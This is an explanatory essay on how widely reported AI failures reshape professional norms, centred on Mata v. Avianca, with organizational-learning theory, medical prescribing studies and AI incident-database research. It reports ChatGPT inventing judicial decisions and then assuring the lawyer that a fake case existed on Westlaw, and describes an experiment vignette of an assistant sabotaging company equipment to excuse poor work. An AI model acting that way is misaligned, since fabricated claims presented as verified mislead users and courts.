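# How a single well-known AI failure changes professional norms, and how fast

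## What is a salient failure, and what would count as learning from it?

A salient failure is a single failure reported so widely that most members of a profession have heard of it. For lawyers who use artificial intelligence, the standard example is *Mata v. Avianca*, a passenger's suit against an airline over a knee injury. On March 1, 2023, the passenger's lawyers filed a brief in a New York federal court citing six judicial decisions that did not exist. One of the lawyers had asked the chatbot ChatGPT for supporting cases, and it had made them up. Judge P. Kevin Castel's *Opinion and Order on Sanctions* (2023) found that the lawyers continued to stand by the decisions after the airline's lawyers and the court had both failed to find them. False content that an AI model presents as fact is called a hallucination.

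Medicine and transport also have stories of AI failures, about chatbots that harmed patients and a driverless car that dragged a pedestrian. In each case, the questions are how soon people in the field changed the way they work, and whether the change protected them against anything other than a repeat of the same failure.

Salience measures how far the news travelled, which need not match the harm. The damage Castel listed in *Mata* was to other people's time and money, to the client's chances and to the reputation of the courts. Yet the case reached nearly everyone it could have taught. Chief Judge Jennifer Walker Elrod (2026), in *Fletcher v. Experian Information Solutions*, called it the first high-profile incident of its kind in the federal courts, and wrote that after so many news stories, courses and articles no lawyer can plead ignorance of the risk. That is a judge's presumption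 and no poll of lawyers, but it has practical force for anyone caught today. (When a sudden, harmful event draws the public and policymakers to a problem at the same moment, political scientists call it a focusing event.)

A professional norm is a shared expectation about how members of a profession should work. It may be unwritten, set out in guidance, taught, or legally binding, and these forms can conflict, as they did in *Mata*. Under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a lawyer who signs a filing certifies, after a reasonable inquiry, that its legal arguments have a basis. Peter LoDuca, who signed the brief, followed a looser norm. He had known its author, Steven Schwartz, for more than twenty-five years, so he read the draft for style and did not look up any of the cases it cited.

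### Five layers of a norm

A norm has five layers, and one can change without the others. The layer that ultimately matters is what individuals do, for example whether the person who signs a brief has read the cases it cites.

Guidance is advice with no penalty attached. An early example is Hinshaw's *New York Lawyer Who Cited Non-Existent Cases Generated by ChatGPT* (2023), a law firm's alert to other lawyers about *Mata*. Later that year, Lyon's *Fake Cases Real Consequences* (2023) explained to readers of a New York State Bar Association journal that ChatGPT can reproduce the form of a legal citation without any connection to a legal database, so the citations it generates look real.

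Professions can deliver advice through training that members must attend. American lawyers get this training mostly through continuing legal education, the courses most states require to keep a license. A judge can also order an offender to take training, as the bankruptcy judge Michael Slade did, according to PC Gamer's *Judge sends hangdog lawyer to AI school after he's caught using ChatGPT*.

Binding rules are those that a court or licensing body can punish people for breaking. They range from national rules of procedure, such as Rule 11, to standing orders, which a single judge sets for everyone who appears in that judge's court. Enforcement means imposing the punishment, and penalties vary considerably. Elrod's court ordered a lawyer to pay $2,500 over a brief with 16 fabricated quotations. A New York federal judge ended an attorney's case as a sanction for false AI citations and then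 ordered him to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who had exposed him, according to Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K*.

### Why a rule can change and practice stay the same

Professions largely write and enforce their own norms. Through licensing boards, associations and disciplinary panels, members have a large say in who may practice, what students learn and which conduct leads to the loss of a license. The state backs these bodies, but most of the people who draft the rules and hear complaints come from the profession. In American law, many of them are judges, who are also lawyers.

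Elrod's account of her own court, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, is a fair example of how this works. After *Mata* and similar reports, three of its judges formed a subcommittee and drafted a rule. Lawyers and people representing themselves would have had to certify either that they had used no generative AI or that a human had checked its output. The court published the draft and received thirteen comments from judges, professors and practicing lawyers. Many objected that existing rules already required accurate filings. The court agreed, dropped the draft and posted a reminder on its website.

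There are real arguments for and against that decision. A general duty of accuracy covers errors that nobody anticipated, while a rule about generative AI covers only one tool and may become outdated. But the general duty doesn't specify any step that a lawyer must take, and it was fully in force when LoDuca signed. The two lawyers in *Mata* broke rules that already covered their conduct, and a court cannot prevent that by drafting rules alone.

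In a 1974 book, which the online profile *Chris Argyris* quotes at length, the organizational theorist Chris Argyris and his co-author Donald Schön distinguished a person's espoused theory from their theory-in-use. The espoused theory is how people say they would act. The theory-in-use is what actually governs their behavior, and they may be unaware of it. New guidance and rules readily change the espoused theory, and any lawyer will now agree that AI output must be verified. Whether the same lawyer verifies it late at night reflects their theory-in-use, and this usually stays hidden until an opponent or a judge looks up the citations.

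Brinsa's *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* describes a lawyer who led his firm's AI subcommittee. The firm had adopted an AI policy and trained more than 200 of its staff, but he still filed a brief containing quotations that did not exist. When he learned of the error, he submitted a correction that removed the quotation marks but left the inaccurate account of the cases. The court did not penalize the firm and ordered him to pay $2,500 himself. One case can't show how often this happens, but it does show that a lawyer can have a policy, training and personal expertise and still lack the habit of checking his work.

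### Lag, and the date from which it runs

Lag is the time between the first wide report of a failure and a given response to it. For *Mata*, lag is counted from May 27, 2023. By that day the *New York Times* had run the story, and the software developer Simon Willison (2023), in *Lawyer cites fake cases invented by ChatGPT, judge is not amused*, was piecing together a timeline from the court file for readers outside the law.

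The measured lag depends on the starting date. Hinshaw sent its alert on May 31, four days after the first wide report on May 27 and 91 days after the brief was filed. Measured from Castel's sanctions on June 22, the lag is negative, because the alert came three weeks earlier. The first wide report is the fairest starting date because a profession cannot respond to something it has not heard of. But starting there excludes the time before the failure was widely known, including the 73 days after the airline's lawyers told the court on March 15 that they could not locate most of the cited cases.

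The lag between a failure and a response varies from days for an alert to perhaps years for a binding rule. A rule has two lags if it is adopted on one date and takes effect on another. A short lag does not prove that the failure caused the response. The evidence for a causal link is strongest when the people responding name the failure themselves, as Elrod did for her court's subcommittee.

### Correcting the error or revising the assumption

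A fast response to a failure is of little use if it fixes the wrong thing. Argyris and Schön defined learning as the detection and correction of error. Their 1978 book, the subject of Psych Safety's *Organizational Learning*, distinguished two forms of it. In single-loop learning, an organization corrects the error but keeps its policies and objectives. In double-loop learning, it also changes the underlying norms, policies and objectives. Argyris (1982) used a thermostat to explain the difference in *Organizational Learning and Management Information Systems*. A thermostat that turns the heat on and off to keep a room at 68 degrees is doing single-loop learning. It would be doing double-loop learning if it could question whether to keep the room at 68 degrees.

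Argyris thought the great majority of learning in organizations was single-loop, and often rightly so, since most errors need nothing more. But single-loop learning falls short when the underlying assumption is wrong. He described a large newspaper whose top managers competed with one another in ways that harmed the paper. They insisted that a clearer structure and a tighter financial information system would fix the problem. A year after both were in place, certain errors had disappeared, but the more difficult ones remained, hidden inside the new system and harder to get at than before.

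Lawyers could respond to *Mata* with either kind of repair. The single-loop repair is to look up every citation in a legal database and delete the ones that return nothing. This leaves in place the assumption that text which reads like legal research must have come from research. Schwartz, who took ChatGPT for something like a "super search engine", kept that assumption even when he could not find one of its cases. He testified that he thought the case might be unpublished or hard to access. A double-loop repair drops the assumption and treats fluent text as unsupported until somebody has read the source.

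An error already in the case record shows how the two repairs differ. *Varghese*, the most elaborate of the fake opinions, cited several real decisions by their correct names and numbers. Castel looked them up and found that they lacked the language quoted from them or did not support the point. A lawyer who searched a database for those decisions would find them all, and would discover the problem only by reading them. In 2026 Elrod wrote that the problem in her courts now often takes this form, with false quotations and statements of law attributed to real cases.

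In *Teaching Smart People How to Learn*, a 1991 article, Argyris argued that trained professionals are especially prone to stop at the easier repair. Because they have succeeded at nearly everything, he reasoned, they have little practice at failing, and they turn defensive and blame others when something goes wrong. He described a consulting team whose manager spent three hours going over his own mistakes and then asked the members for theirs. They blamed the client and the managers. The evidence is limited, because Argyris drew his argument from fifteen years of studying management consultants and extended it to other knowledge workers by analogy. The profile *Chris Argyris* also notes that he and his associates did most of the research on his models. His argument does fit how some lawyers first saw *Mata*. Writing for the Maryland State Bar Association, Langham (2026) recalled that fake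 citations once seemed the work of "distant and careless lawyers", and called that view an illusion. Lawyers who attribute the failure to other people's carelessness have no reason to examine their own habits.

### Four tests

Nobody can directly observe whether a profession has revised its assumptions, but its failures provide evidence. A response to a failure is a patch if it prevents only the failure that was in the news, or close copies of it. It generalizes if it also prevents failures of a different kind, or the same failure in another setting. Single-loop learning tends to produce patches, but not always. An office rule that someone must read every source before signing would prevent a wide range of errors even if no one reconsidered their assumptions.

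Willison made an early prediction about which of these *Mata* would bring. People ignore warnings on a screen but respond to stories, he reasoned, so he hoped this one would "inoculate a lot of lawyers and other professionals against making similar mistakes". Two years later Willison (2025), in *AI Hallucination Cases*, called the assumption naive. Inoculation is still a useful idea to test, because it can mean at least four things:

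1. Does the same failure recur in the same profession? For *Mata*, the question is whether lawyers still file briefs that cite cases no court ever decided.
2. Do related failures in that profession decline? Lawyers would also have to file fewer false quotations from real cases, and fewer invented facts like the police testimony in The Jerusalem Post's *New Mexico court fines lawyer for ChatGPT use in murder conviction appeal*.
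3. Do other professions avoid the same failure? Scientists cite for a living too, and Yin (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, put the number of invented references in research papers in 2025 alone at 146,932, on a conservative estimate.
4. Does the response prevent failures that nobody had yet seen? A lawyer who had absorbed *Mata* would have to catch a new kind of AI error the first time it crossed the desk, before any court had described it.

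Sanctions law addresses only part of this list. Rule 11 limited Castel to sanctions that would deter "repetition of the conduct or comparable conduct by others similarly situated", which covers repeated and related failures by lawyers but not by anyone else.

Recurrence can mislead in both directions, although it looks like the easiest sign of learning to measure. Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher in Paris, keeps a database of court decisions about hallucinated material. *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) reports that his count fell over the first three quarters of 2026, which Charlotin largely credits to better AI models and tools. If he is right, lawyers would look safer even if they had changed nothing. The count could also rise while each lawyer grew more careful, if many more of them started using the tools. It also includes people who are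 not lawyers. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) reports, from the same database, that about 60 percent of the American cases came from self-represented litigants, whom no bar association trains or disciplines.

It is best to decide which kinds of error count as "related" failures before looking at the numbers, because otherwise the category can be adjusted to fit whatever has recently gone up or down. Comparisons between professions need similar care. A field may avoid invented citations because it cites little, or because its editors were checking references long before *Mata*.

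Whether people have learned to prevent unseen failures is hardest to judge, because a failure that never happened leaves no record. The evidence has to be indirect, such as who noticed a new kind of error when it first appeared and whether they caught it before it did harm. In fields that count all their accidents, the counts can also show whether the total fell or only the kind that made the news.

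## Why does one failure move people when many similar ones do not?

Most AI failures that reach the news bring little response. The AI Incident Database is a public collection of AI failures, drawn from news stories that people submit and editors review. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) found that the database held 962 incidents by March 2025, and that its editors had tagged a response of any kind to 48 of them. Severity does not explain the difference. *Mata* injured nobody but changed how courts talk about AI. A man in Chicago spent nearly a year in custody on a murder charge that relied on audio from a gunshot-detection system, and the database has no tagged response to his case.

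### From one memory to a public issue

In a 1973 paper, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman proposed that people judge how common something is partly by how easily examples come to mind, a shortcut they called the availability heuristic. In one of their experiments, people listened to a list of names and then judged whether it held more men or more women. When the women were famous and the men less so, most listeners thought the women outnumbered the men, although there were slightly more men. The shortcut usually works because common things tend to be easier to recall. It misleads when something other than frequency, such as fame, makes examples easy to recall.

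A lawyer who has heard about *Mata* will probably give a higher estimate of the chance that a chatbot invents a case, and for many lawyers in 2023 the higher estimate was closer to the truth. But what they remember is an invented case, so a false quotation from a real case may not feel like the same danger. If people take precautions against what they can picture, availability will tend to produce precautions against the failure they remember rather than related ones.

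Availability describes how one person's memory affects their judgment, so it can't explain why a whole profession remembers the same story. The psychologist Paul Slovic offered a partial explanation in a 1987 article in *Science*, where he argued that people treat some accidents as signals. A train wreck that kills many passengers may cause little wider disturbance because people think they understand trains, but a small accident at a nuclear reactor can cause an enormous one because people take it as a warning that the experts do not have the technology under control. The 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island power plant killed nobody at the time, yet it brought heavy costs and tighter regulation to the entire American nuclear industry. *Mata* fits this pattern quite well. Lawyers had long been missing citations, but a machine that wrote whole judicial opinions was new to nearly all of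 them.

In 1988 Roger Kasperson, Slovic and several colleagues included signals in a broader theory, the social amplification of risk. News of an event passes through reporters, scientists, officials, campaigners and friends, who each select and interpret parts of it, and this can strengthen or weaken the signal. The effects then spread from the victims to the company, its industry and sometimes other technologies. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a small example. The AI Incident Database published an informal blog post saying that fraud with deepfakes, AI-made imitations of real people, had become "a default business model". Four days later a *Guardian* headline said such fraud was happening on an industrial scale and attributed this to a "study". The claim may well be right, but it gained authority between the blog and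 the newspaper without any new evidence.

In 1999, the economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein described how this process can feed itself, and called it an availability cascade. People who know little about a risk treat other people's alarm as evidence, and their own alarm then becomes evidence for the next person. Those with doubts often keep quiet, because playing down a danger makes them look callous or ignorant. Campaigners, companies and politicians can start or steer a cascade by choosing an event and keeping it in view. Kuran and Sunstein worried that governments would spend heavily on small risks while neglecting larger ones. But a fear that spreads by cascade can still be correct, so finding a cascade doesn't settle whether the reaction was excessive.

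The political scientist Thomas Birkland studied how events get the attention of people who write rules, most fully in his 1997 book *After Disaster*. He describes a focusing event as fairly rare, with actual or threatened harm that falls on a recognizable place or group. The public learns of it as soon as policymakers do, so officials and industries have little chance to prepare a reassuring explanation. Groups that already wanted change can then use the event as proof, while groups that prefer the existing policy try to present it as a freak accident. If no organized group takes up the event, it may get attention without changing policy. It also helps if someone has already drafted a bill. Harm that accumulates through thousands of small errors is not a focusing event, because there is no single day when everyone hears about it.

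All of these accounts are easier to apply after a failure has become famous, when anyone can find the vivid detail or eager campaigner that made it so. Records of what people decided before and after a bad event are stronger evidence, and medicine has kept such records for decades.

### A bleed, a stroke and the next prescription

Atrial fibrillation is an irregular heartbeat that allows blood clots to form, and a clot that reaches the brain causes a stroke. The drug warfarin helps prevent clots but can cause serious bleeding. A doctor can therefore harm a patient by prescribing it or by withholding it. *Impact of adverse events on prescribing warfarin in patients with atrial fibrillation* (Choudhry, Anderson and colleagues, 2006) used health records from Ontario, Canada, to compare how doctors reacted to each kind of harm.

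The researchers found 530 physicians who had a patient on warfarin admitted to hospital with a major bleed, and who had cared for other patients with the same heart condition in both the 90 days before the bleed and the 90 days after. For each physician, they compared the last such patient before the bleed with the first one after it. Comparing each doctor with themselves removes fixed differences between doctors in training or tolerance for risk. As a check, the researchers also tracked prescriptions for ACE inhibitors, a group of heart and blood pressure drugs. If the doctors had become warier of prescribing anything, those prescriptions should have fallen too.

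The share of patients who received warfarin fell from 48.5 percent before the bleed to 41.9 percent after it. The researchers made the same comparison for three later periods, then repeated all of it for physicians whose patient had suffered a stroke while not taking warfarin (704 of them in the first period). The table gives the odds of a warfarin prescription after the event relative to the odds before it, with 95 percent confidence intervals. A value of 1.00 means no change.

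| Days after the event | After a bleed on warfarin | After a stroke without warfarin |
|---|---|---|
| 0–90 | 0.79 (0.62–1.00) | 0.95 (0.75–1.19) |
| 91–180 | 0.60 (0.46–0.79) | 1.05 (0.82–1.34) |
| 181–270 | 0.61 (0.46–0.81) | 1.22 (0.96–1.55) |
| 271–360 | 0.72 (0.54–0.97) | 1.23 (0.96–1.58) |

Odds are the chance of getting the drug divided by the chance of not getting it. From a starting rate of 48 percent, 40 percent lower odds mean a rate of about 36 percent, or about a quarter fewer patients getting the drug. Prescriptions of ACE inhibitors did not change significantly in any period.

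Choudhry and colleagues found no significant change in warfarin prescribing after a patient's stroke. Some doctors may still have become a little readier to prescribe, because the analysis could reliably detect only a rise in the odds of about 30 percent or more, and the last two estimates are above 20 percent. Even so, the ranges for the change in prescribing 91 to 180 days after a bleed and after a stroke do not overlap, and chance is unlikely to explain a gap that large.

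Ease of recall can't account for this gap by itself, because a stroke is surely as dramatic and memorable as a bleed. Choudhry's team also drew on the "chagrin factor", the physician Alvan Feinstein's 1985 proposal that doctors avoid the choice they would most regret. They may regret harm they caused by acting more than harm they allowed by not acting. Nakamura, a member of a Japanese health ministry committee on compensation for the side effects of cancer drugs, attached the study to a submission and argued that doctors don't feel responsible for the stroke because they see it as the disease getting worse, not as a result of their own decision. Both explanations are plausible, but the researchers had only prescription records and could not ask the doctors their reasons.

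The same asymmetry probably shapes what professions learn from AI. When a hospital's software gives dangerous advice, people have an event to report and someone to blame. But if a doctor misses a diagnosis that good software would have caught, it looks like ordinary bad luck. The AI Incident Database accepts only events that implicate an AI system, so it contains the first kind of case and almost none of the second. People who learn from salient failures will therefore hear far more about the dangers of using a tool than about the dangers of not using it.

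Overreacting to a failure also harms people. About 92 percent of the patients in the bleeding analysis were at high risk of stroke under American College of Chest Physicians guidelines, and clinical trials had already established that long-term anticlotting treatment reduces that risk. At the largest effect in the table, about 12 in every 100 patients went without a drug their doctor would have prescribed before the bleed. The researchers did not count the strokes that followed. Withholding warfarin may have been right for some of those patients, but doctors were already giving it to only 30 to 60 percent of the people who should have had it. Nakamura feared that cancer doctors would similarly withhold treatment to avoid being blamed for its side effects.

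### The next delivery

One could still defend the doctors in Ontario, because a bleed might teach a physician something true about warfarin or about which patients tolerate it. Obstetricians are much harder to defend this way, because their consecutive patients usually have little in common except the doctor.

Manasvini Singh, a health economist at UMass Amherst, studied 86,345 deliveries by 231 physicians at two academic hospitals over 21 years. According to the university, a complication in a cesarean delivery made the physician 0.6 to 2.4 percentage points more likely to deliver the next baby vaginally, and a complication in a vaginal delivery made a cesarean 0.1 to 1.1 points more likely next time. The ranges reflect different statistical models. In *People use mental shortcuts to make difficult decisions*, an article in The Conversation, Singh translated the upper estimates into about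 50 potentially inappropriate vaginal deliveries and 23 potentially inappropriate cesareans per hospital per year.

The effect for any one patient is small. In *Physicians' flawed heuristics in the delivery room*, a commentary on Singh's paper, Li and Colby (2021) point out that only the most recent delivery had an influence, while complications two, three or four patients earlier had none. The influence also disappeared when the two deliveries were more than 72 hours apart. More experienced physicians switched more often than less experienced ones. The mother or baby was somewhat more likely to die after a switch that followed a complication than after a switch that followed an uneventful delivery.

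These doctors switched away from whichever option they had just used, which supports the idea that people avoid repeating an action that ended badly. Li and Colby suggest that recent and emotional events come to mind most easily, and that a worried doctor may also order tests or look for symptoms that justify the switch. Singh's records are not enough to tell these causes apart.

The effect of a complicated delivery faded within three days, while the effect of a bleed lasted most of a year. Neither study was designed to explain this difference, but feedback may be one reason. An obstetrician soon sees another delivery go well, whereas a doctor who withholds warfarin sees nothing happen, which looks like success. If this is right, overreaction will last longest where people stop using something altogether, because they never collect the evidence that would change their minds.

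Changing course after a failure is sometimes reasonable. Singh gives the example of a doctor who misses an important diagnosis and then orders more tests, which is an improvement if the doctor had been ordering too few. Li and Colby argue more generally that switching makes sense when the next case closely resembles the last one. For AI, this depends on how similar the systems are. A fault in one chatbot is good evidence about every copy of the same model, but much weaker evidence about a model that another company trained on different data.

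### Does one AI's failure count against the others?

People tend to assume that AI systems are alike. In *Algorithmic Transference*, Longoni, Cian and Kyung (2023) ran 13 preregistered studies with 3,724 participants. One study adapted a real news story about a disabled woman in Arkansas whose home care was cut from 56 hours a week to 32. Half the participants read that an algorithm had made the decision, and half that a person had. The first group then rated, from 1 to 7, how likely an algorithm doing the same job in Kentucky was to make wrong calculations, and the second group rated a person doing that job. The average was 5.32 for the algorithm and 4.84 for the person. Studies using different stories also found gaps of about half a point in a nationally representative sample and among people who worked or had trained in technology.

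These comparisons included no group that read about no failure, so the higher ratings could partly reflect an existing belief that algorithms make more mistakes. A further study with 502 people reduced that problem by telling everyone that 35 to 40 percent of unemployment benefit calculations were wrong on average. The gap remained, at 5.44 against 4.77. Participants also rated algorithms as more similar to one another than people are, and this statistically accounted for about 70 percent of the gap. Scores on a 16-question test of AI knowledge made no difference. In another study, the gap disappeared when the story described the decision-maker that failed as one of a varied group with little in common.

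In *The AI Double Standard*, Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis (2024) asked whether moral judgments spread in the same way. In their first experiment, 720 people read about a chatbot or human assistant at work. The assistant either followed standard procedure or deliberately installed malicious software on company equipment to use the damage as an excuse for falling behind. Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, how likely such assistants in general were to act immorally. The misconduct raised the average rating from 2.74 to 3.93 for chatbot assistants and from 2.67 to 3.49 for human ones. The difference between these two increases was not statistically significant.

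The second experiment, with 684 people, named the assistant Ezal and asked about all AIs or all humans. This time the misconduct lowered opinions of AIs in general and left opinions of humans in general unchanged. Manoli and colleagues call this a double standard. They may be right, but they named the assistant, widened the group and asked every participant about both humans and AIs in the same experiment, so it is unclear which change kept opinions of humans from falling. People also know many humans, so one bad assistant is weak evidence about humans in general.

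*When Algorithms Go Bad* (2021), a Journal of Marketing press release about research on errors that damage a brand, seems to point the other way. In it, the researcher Sarial-Abi says people are "more forgiving" of algorithms than of humans when they fail. The findings are compatible because forgiveness concerns blame for a past error, while Longoni's participants were predicting the next one. A customer can excuse an algorithm because it does not know any better and, for the same reason, expect the next algorithm to do just as badly.

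The experiments do not establish that this spreading distrust makes people more careful with every AI system. Reading a short story moved participants' ratings by half a point or a point, and no one observed whether they checked anything afterward. People can distrust a tool without taking steps to catch its errors. The lawyer who led his firm's AI subcommittee presumably distrusted AI already, and he still filed false quotations.

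Distrust without precautions can leave people worse off. Longoni and colleagues warn that failures in one government program may discourage people from applying for other public services. Someone who gives up on a benefit because of an algorithm in another state loses the money, and no algorithm becomes more accurate. Stressing how much systems differ worked as a remedy in their experiment, and it can correct unfair suspicion. Outside the laboratory, however, it can also give users of a newer or more expensive product a reason to assume that the famous failure could not happen there. The most useful lesson would identify which property caused the failure, so that people could look for it in other systems rather than distrust all AI or blame only one chatbot.

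### Which failures get a response

Public reactions to real failures are more selective than reactions in an experiment, where everyone has to read the story. Across the 48 incidents with a response in Richards's study, the editors had tagged 163 news reports as responses. They had set out to record official statements from the organizations that built or used the AI, but only 5 of the reports met that definition. Many of the others recorded reactions from victims, parents, campaigners and legislators, or remarks that journalists had obtained from companies, which often blamed a supplier or the user. In the five official responses, the organizations promised to learn but did not explain what they would do differently.

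Incidents with an obvious culprit drew a response less often than those with no known culprit. One organization had both developed and deployed the system in almost 45 percent of all incidents, but in only 33 percent of those with a response. Incidents with no known developer or deployer made up 9.4 percent of the total and 29 percent of those with a response. That is roughly 16 responses to 430 incidents where one organization was plainly responsible, and 14 responses to 90 where the responsible party was unknown. The response counts are small, and the editors' habits affect them. Most of the incidents without a known culprit involved deepfakes.

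In October 2023, a high school in Westfield, New Jersey, learned that AI-made nude images of female students had circulated among their classmates. A parent wrote to other parents, who organized meetings and demanded action from the school. The police opened an investigation, although they never recovered an image. One of the students, aged 14, started a charity and went to Washington with her mother to meet lawmakers. New Jersey promised a new law, and two members of Congress reintroduced a bill on intimate deepfakes. Richards and colleagues think the lack of any legal remedy drove the reaction. Under Birkland's theory, the parents would matter more, because they were an organized group with a clear grievance and recognizable victims. The two explanations are compatible, and one case can't show which factor mattered more.

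Small details can also set one failure apart from many others like it. The database lists 41 Tesla crashes among incidents in which a large technology company was responsible and users were harmed. People have usually blamed the driver after crashes of self-driving or partly automated cars. But when a Tesla hit a parked police car or fire truck, journalists were more willing to ask why the company could sell the system at all, even though the technology was the same. A car's failure to detect a fire truck makes a better story, and perhaps a better signal in Slovic's sense, because a fire truck should be among the easiest things to see.

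AI failures involving governments drew little reaction. Richards's team found only one tagged response among the incidents where a known company had supplied a government agency. In that case, a successful lawsuit forced the Detroit police to tighten their rules on facial recognition after three false arrests.

Mumtaz, Noor and Mumtaz (2026), in *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance*, found a much higher response rate in the same database. They selected 480 incidents from 2020 to 2026, leaving out scams, impersonation and other deliberate misuse, and used software to search the reports for key terms. In 57.5 percent of the incidents, they found signs that someone had recalled, suspended or removed the system. This differs from 48 out of 962 mainly because the two studies defined a response differently. Richards's team counted incidents that editors had tagged by hand, in a scheme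 that began only in 2023, while the keyword search would pick up any mention of a shutdown. Neither figure measures how often organizations respond to AI failures in general.

How the organizations responded is more informative than how often they did. Withdrawing a system after public criticism is clearly a patch, because it only stops that system from failing again. Continuous monitoring could catch a different failure in a different system, but Mumtaz and colleagues found evidence of it in only 9.4 percent of the incidents. Outsiders such as journalists, users, researchers and regulators discovered 95 percent of the failures. The true share must be lower, because the incidents were collected from news stories, which rarely cover problems that companies found and fixed in private.

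By the same paper's measure, 87.5 percent of organizations that found their own failures at least partly met the European Union's requirement to monitor AI systems after release, compared with 5.3 percent where outsiders found the failure. This comparison is nearly circular, because the researchers counted the way a failure was detected as part of their evidence that monitoring existed. They also had only 24 cases in which organizations found their own failures. Internal monitoring may well be valuable, but these percentages can't show how valuable.

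A response also requires someone who can act. After one of Uber's test cars killed a pedestrian in 2018, the company suspended its self-driving operations at once. Abraham and colleagues contrast this with deepfake software, which thousands of people had copied before any authority took an interest and which no company could recall. Westfield's parents could create intense demand for action, but they had no company like Uber to turn to.

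### Why more stories need not mean more danger

If attention is this selective, the number of AI failures in the news is a poor measure of how dangerous AI is. Three quantities determine the count:

reported failures = amount of use × failures per use × share of failures reported

The number of stories about a system's failures depends on how much people use it, how often it fails per use, and what share of failures reporters cover. Suppose that use grows fourfold, the failure rate per use halves, and the share covered stays the same. The number of stories doubles, even though each use is half as likely to fail. The share covered can also change. After a famous failure, journalists know what to look for and opponents know what to check, so reports of similar failures can jump just as people start to avoid them. Anyone who counts repeats of a famous failure to test whether a profession has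 learned from it has to account for changes in both use and reporting.

Self-driving cars in California are documented well enough to test how badly news counts can mislead. Companies that test them on public roads must report every collision to the state within ten days and disclose their total mileage each year. Abraham and colleagues compared these mandatory collision reports with the self-driving incidents in the AI Incident Database from January 2019 to February 2025. The database never recorded more than four incidents in a month, while the state recorded as many as 22 collisions. The correlation between the two series was 0.123, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. Allowing for news delays of up to six months did not produce a significant correlation.

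Some of that mismatch is expected, because the state's figures include minor bumps that no newspaper would cover, and the database includes some crashes outside California and some involving Teslas under human supervision. A news count might therefore still be a reasonable record of the worst crashes. But it clearly can't replace the total, and it doesn't show changes that appear in the state's records, including one in mid-2023 and another in early 2020 that was probably due to the pandemic disrupting testing.

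Between December 2020 and November 2024, the number of incidents in the database stayed roughly flat while the cars drove many more miles. Incidents per million miles therefore fell, but the monthly figures were so erratic that the decline could easily be chance (p = 0.274), so the data do not prove that the cars became safer. Still, someone who saw only the flat count could not tell whether the risk was steady or falling.

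Few other uses of AI have a measure of total use comparable to mileage. Charlotin's database, for example, counts court decisions about invented material, but there is no total for the briefs lawyers wrote with AI. Better incident reporting could supply some of these missing totals. Until it does, a rise in stories about a failure might mean that the tool got worse, that more people used it, or that more people were looking for failures.

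## How did one brief full of invented cases change the rules for lawyers?

In *Mata v. Avianca*, the airline asked the court in January 2023 to dismiss the suit because the passenger had missed the two-year deadline in the Montreal Convention, the treaty that governs such claims. His lawyers needed precedents for the argument that an airline's bankruptcy suspends that deadline. Schwartz, who did the research, had practiced only in state courts, and his firm's subscription to the legal database Fastcase gave him limited access to federal cases. He had heard about ChatGPT from the press and his family, so he used that instead.

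Castel described the chat history in his opinion. Schwartz first told ChatGPT to argue his side, and it answered in general terms without citing a case. He then asked for case law, specific holdings and more cases, and ChatGPT made them up. The brief LoDuca signed on March 1 relied on them.

### What the judge punished

In a reply on March 15, Avianca's lawyers listed seven decisions they could not find. LoDuca forwarded the reply to Schwartz without reading it, and Schwartz did not tell him what was in it. In April Castel ordered LoDuca to produce copies of nine decisions. LoDuca asked for more time and lied that he was on vacation, when Schwartz was the one who was away. On April 25 he filed copies or excerpts of eight of the decisions, six of which ChatGPT had written. One of the six cited itself as a precedent and confused the District of Columbia with the state of Washington.

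Schwartz asked ChatGPT whether *Varghese* was a real case. It replied that the case existed and was available on Westlaw and LexisNexis, the two leading commercial databases. He gave conflicting accounts of when and why he asked. Neither he nor LoDuca admitted that the cases were fake until May 25, three weeks after Castel ordered LoDuca to explain why he should not face sanctions.

Castel had raised the question of sanctions himself, so he had to meet a higher standard to impose them. If Avianca had asked for sanctions under Rule 11, the lawyers would have had 21 days to withdraw the brief, and after that Castel could have punished them for unreasonable conduct. A judge in his circuit who acts without such a request must find subjective bad faith, which is worse than carelessness. Castel found it in both men, partly because LoDuca had made no inquiry before signing and Schwartz had not disclosed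 his failed search for *Varghese*.

On June 22, 2023, Castel imposed a $5,000 penalty on the two lawyers and their firm jointly. He also ordered them to send his opinion to their client and to every judge whose name appeared on a fake decision. He did not order training, because the firm had already arranged a mandatory course on technology and AI. If the lawyers had admitted what they had done in March or April, he wrote, the record "would look quite different".

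So the best-known penalty in this field was largely for a cover-up, which is easy to miss in a story about a lawyer who trusted a chatbot. Castel also found, in a footnote that is even easier to miss, that only one of the real decisions cited in the brief fully supported the point it was cited for, and one more partly did. The lesson that chatbots invent cases therefore leaves out much of what was wrong with the brief in *Mata*.

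### Orders within days, guidance within months

Judge Brantley Starr, of the federal district court for northern Texas, issued the first standing order on AI on May 30, 2023, three days after the first wide report of *Mata*. The order required lawyers to certify the accuracy of their filings. Starr told Bloomberg Law that he had started drafting it before the news broke (*Judges Reflect on GenAI Use One Year After ChatGPT's Debut*, 2023). A training conference for judges had alerted him to biased output and the possibility of fake facts.

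*Mata* led Starr to change the wording of his order. He realized that his draft would have let a lawyer check ChatGPT's work by asking ChatGPT, which is roughly what Schwartz had done with *Varghese*, so he required lawyers to check the generated language against traditional databases. Birkland's point about focusing events applies here on a small scale, since a famous failure helps a rule most when somebody has already drafted it.

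More than a dozen judges had followed Starr by late November. Law360's *Judges And Law Scholars Divided Over AI Standing Orders* counted 23 orders by February 2024, more than a third of them from May to July 2023. But only about 2 percent of the country's more than 1,600 federal district and magistrate judges had responded to *Mata* with an order, so most lawyers could appear in federal court without facing any rule about AI.

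State bars took longer and addressed more issues. The Florida Bar published a proposed advisory opinion on November 13, 2023, and the California Bar approved guidelines three days later. The American Bar Association, a voluntary national body whose model rules most states have adapted, issued Formal Opinion 512 on July 29, 2024. It applies existing duties to generative AI, including competence, confidentiality, supervision and honest billing. Under the opinion, lawyers must review AI output before submitting it to a court and correct any errors, including misstatements of law. How carefully they must check other output depends on the tool and the task. The opinion is advisory, but state disciplinary bodies often follow such opinions.

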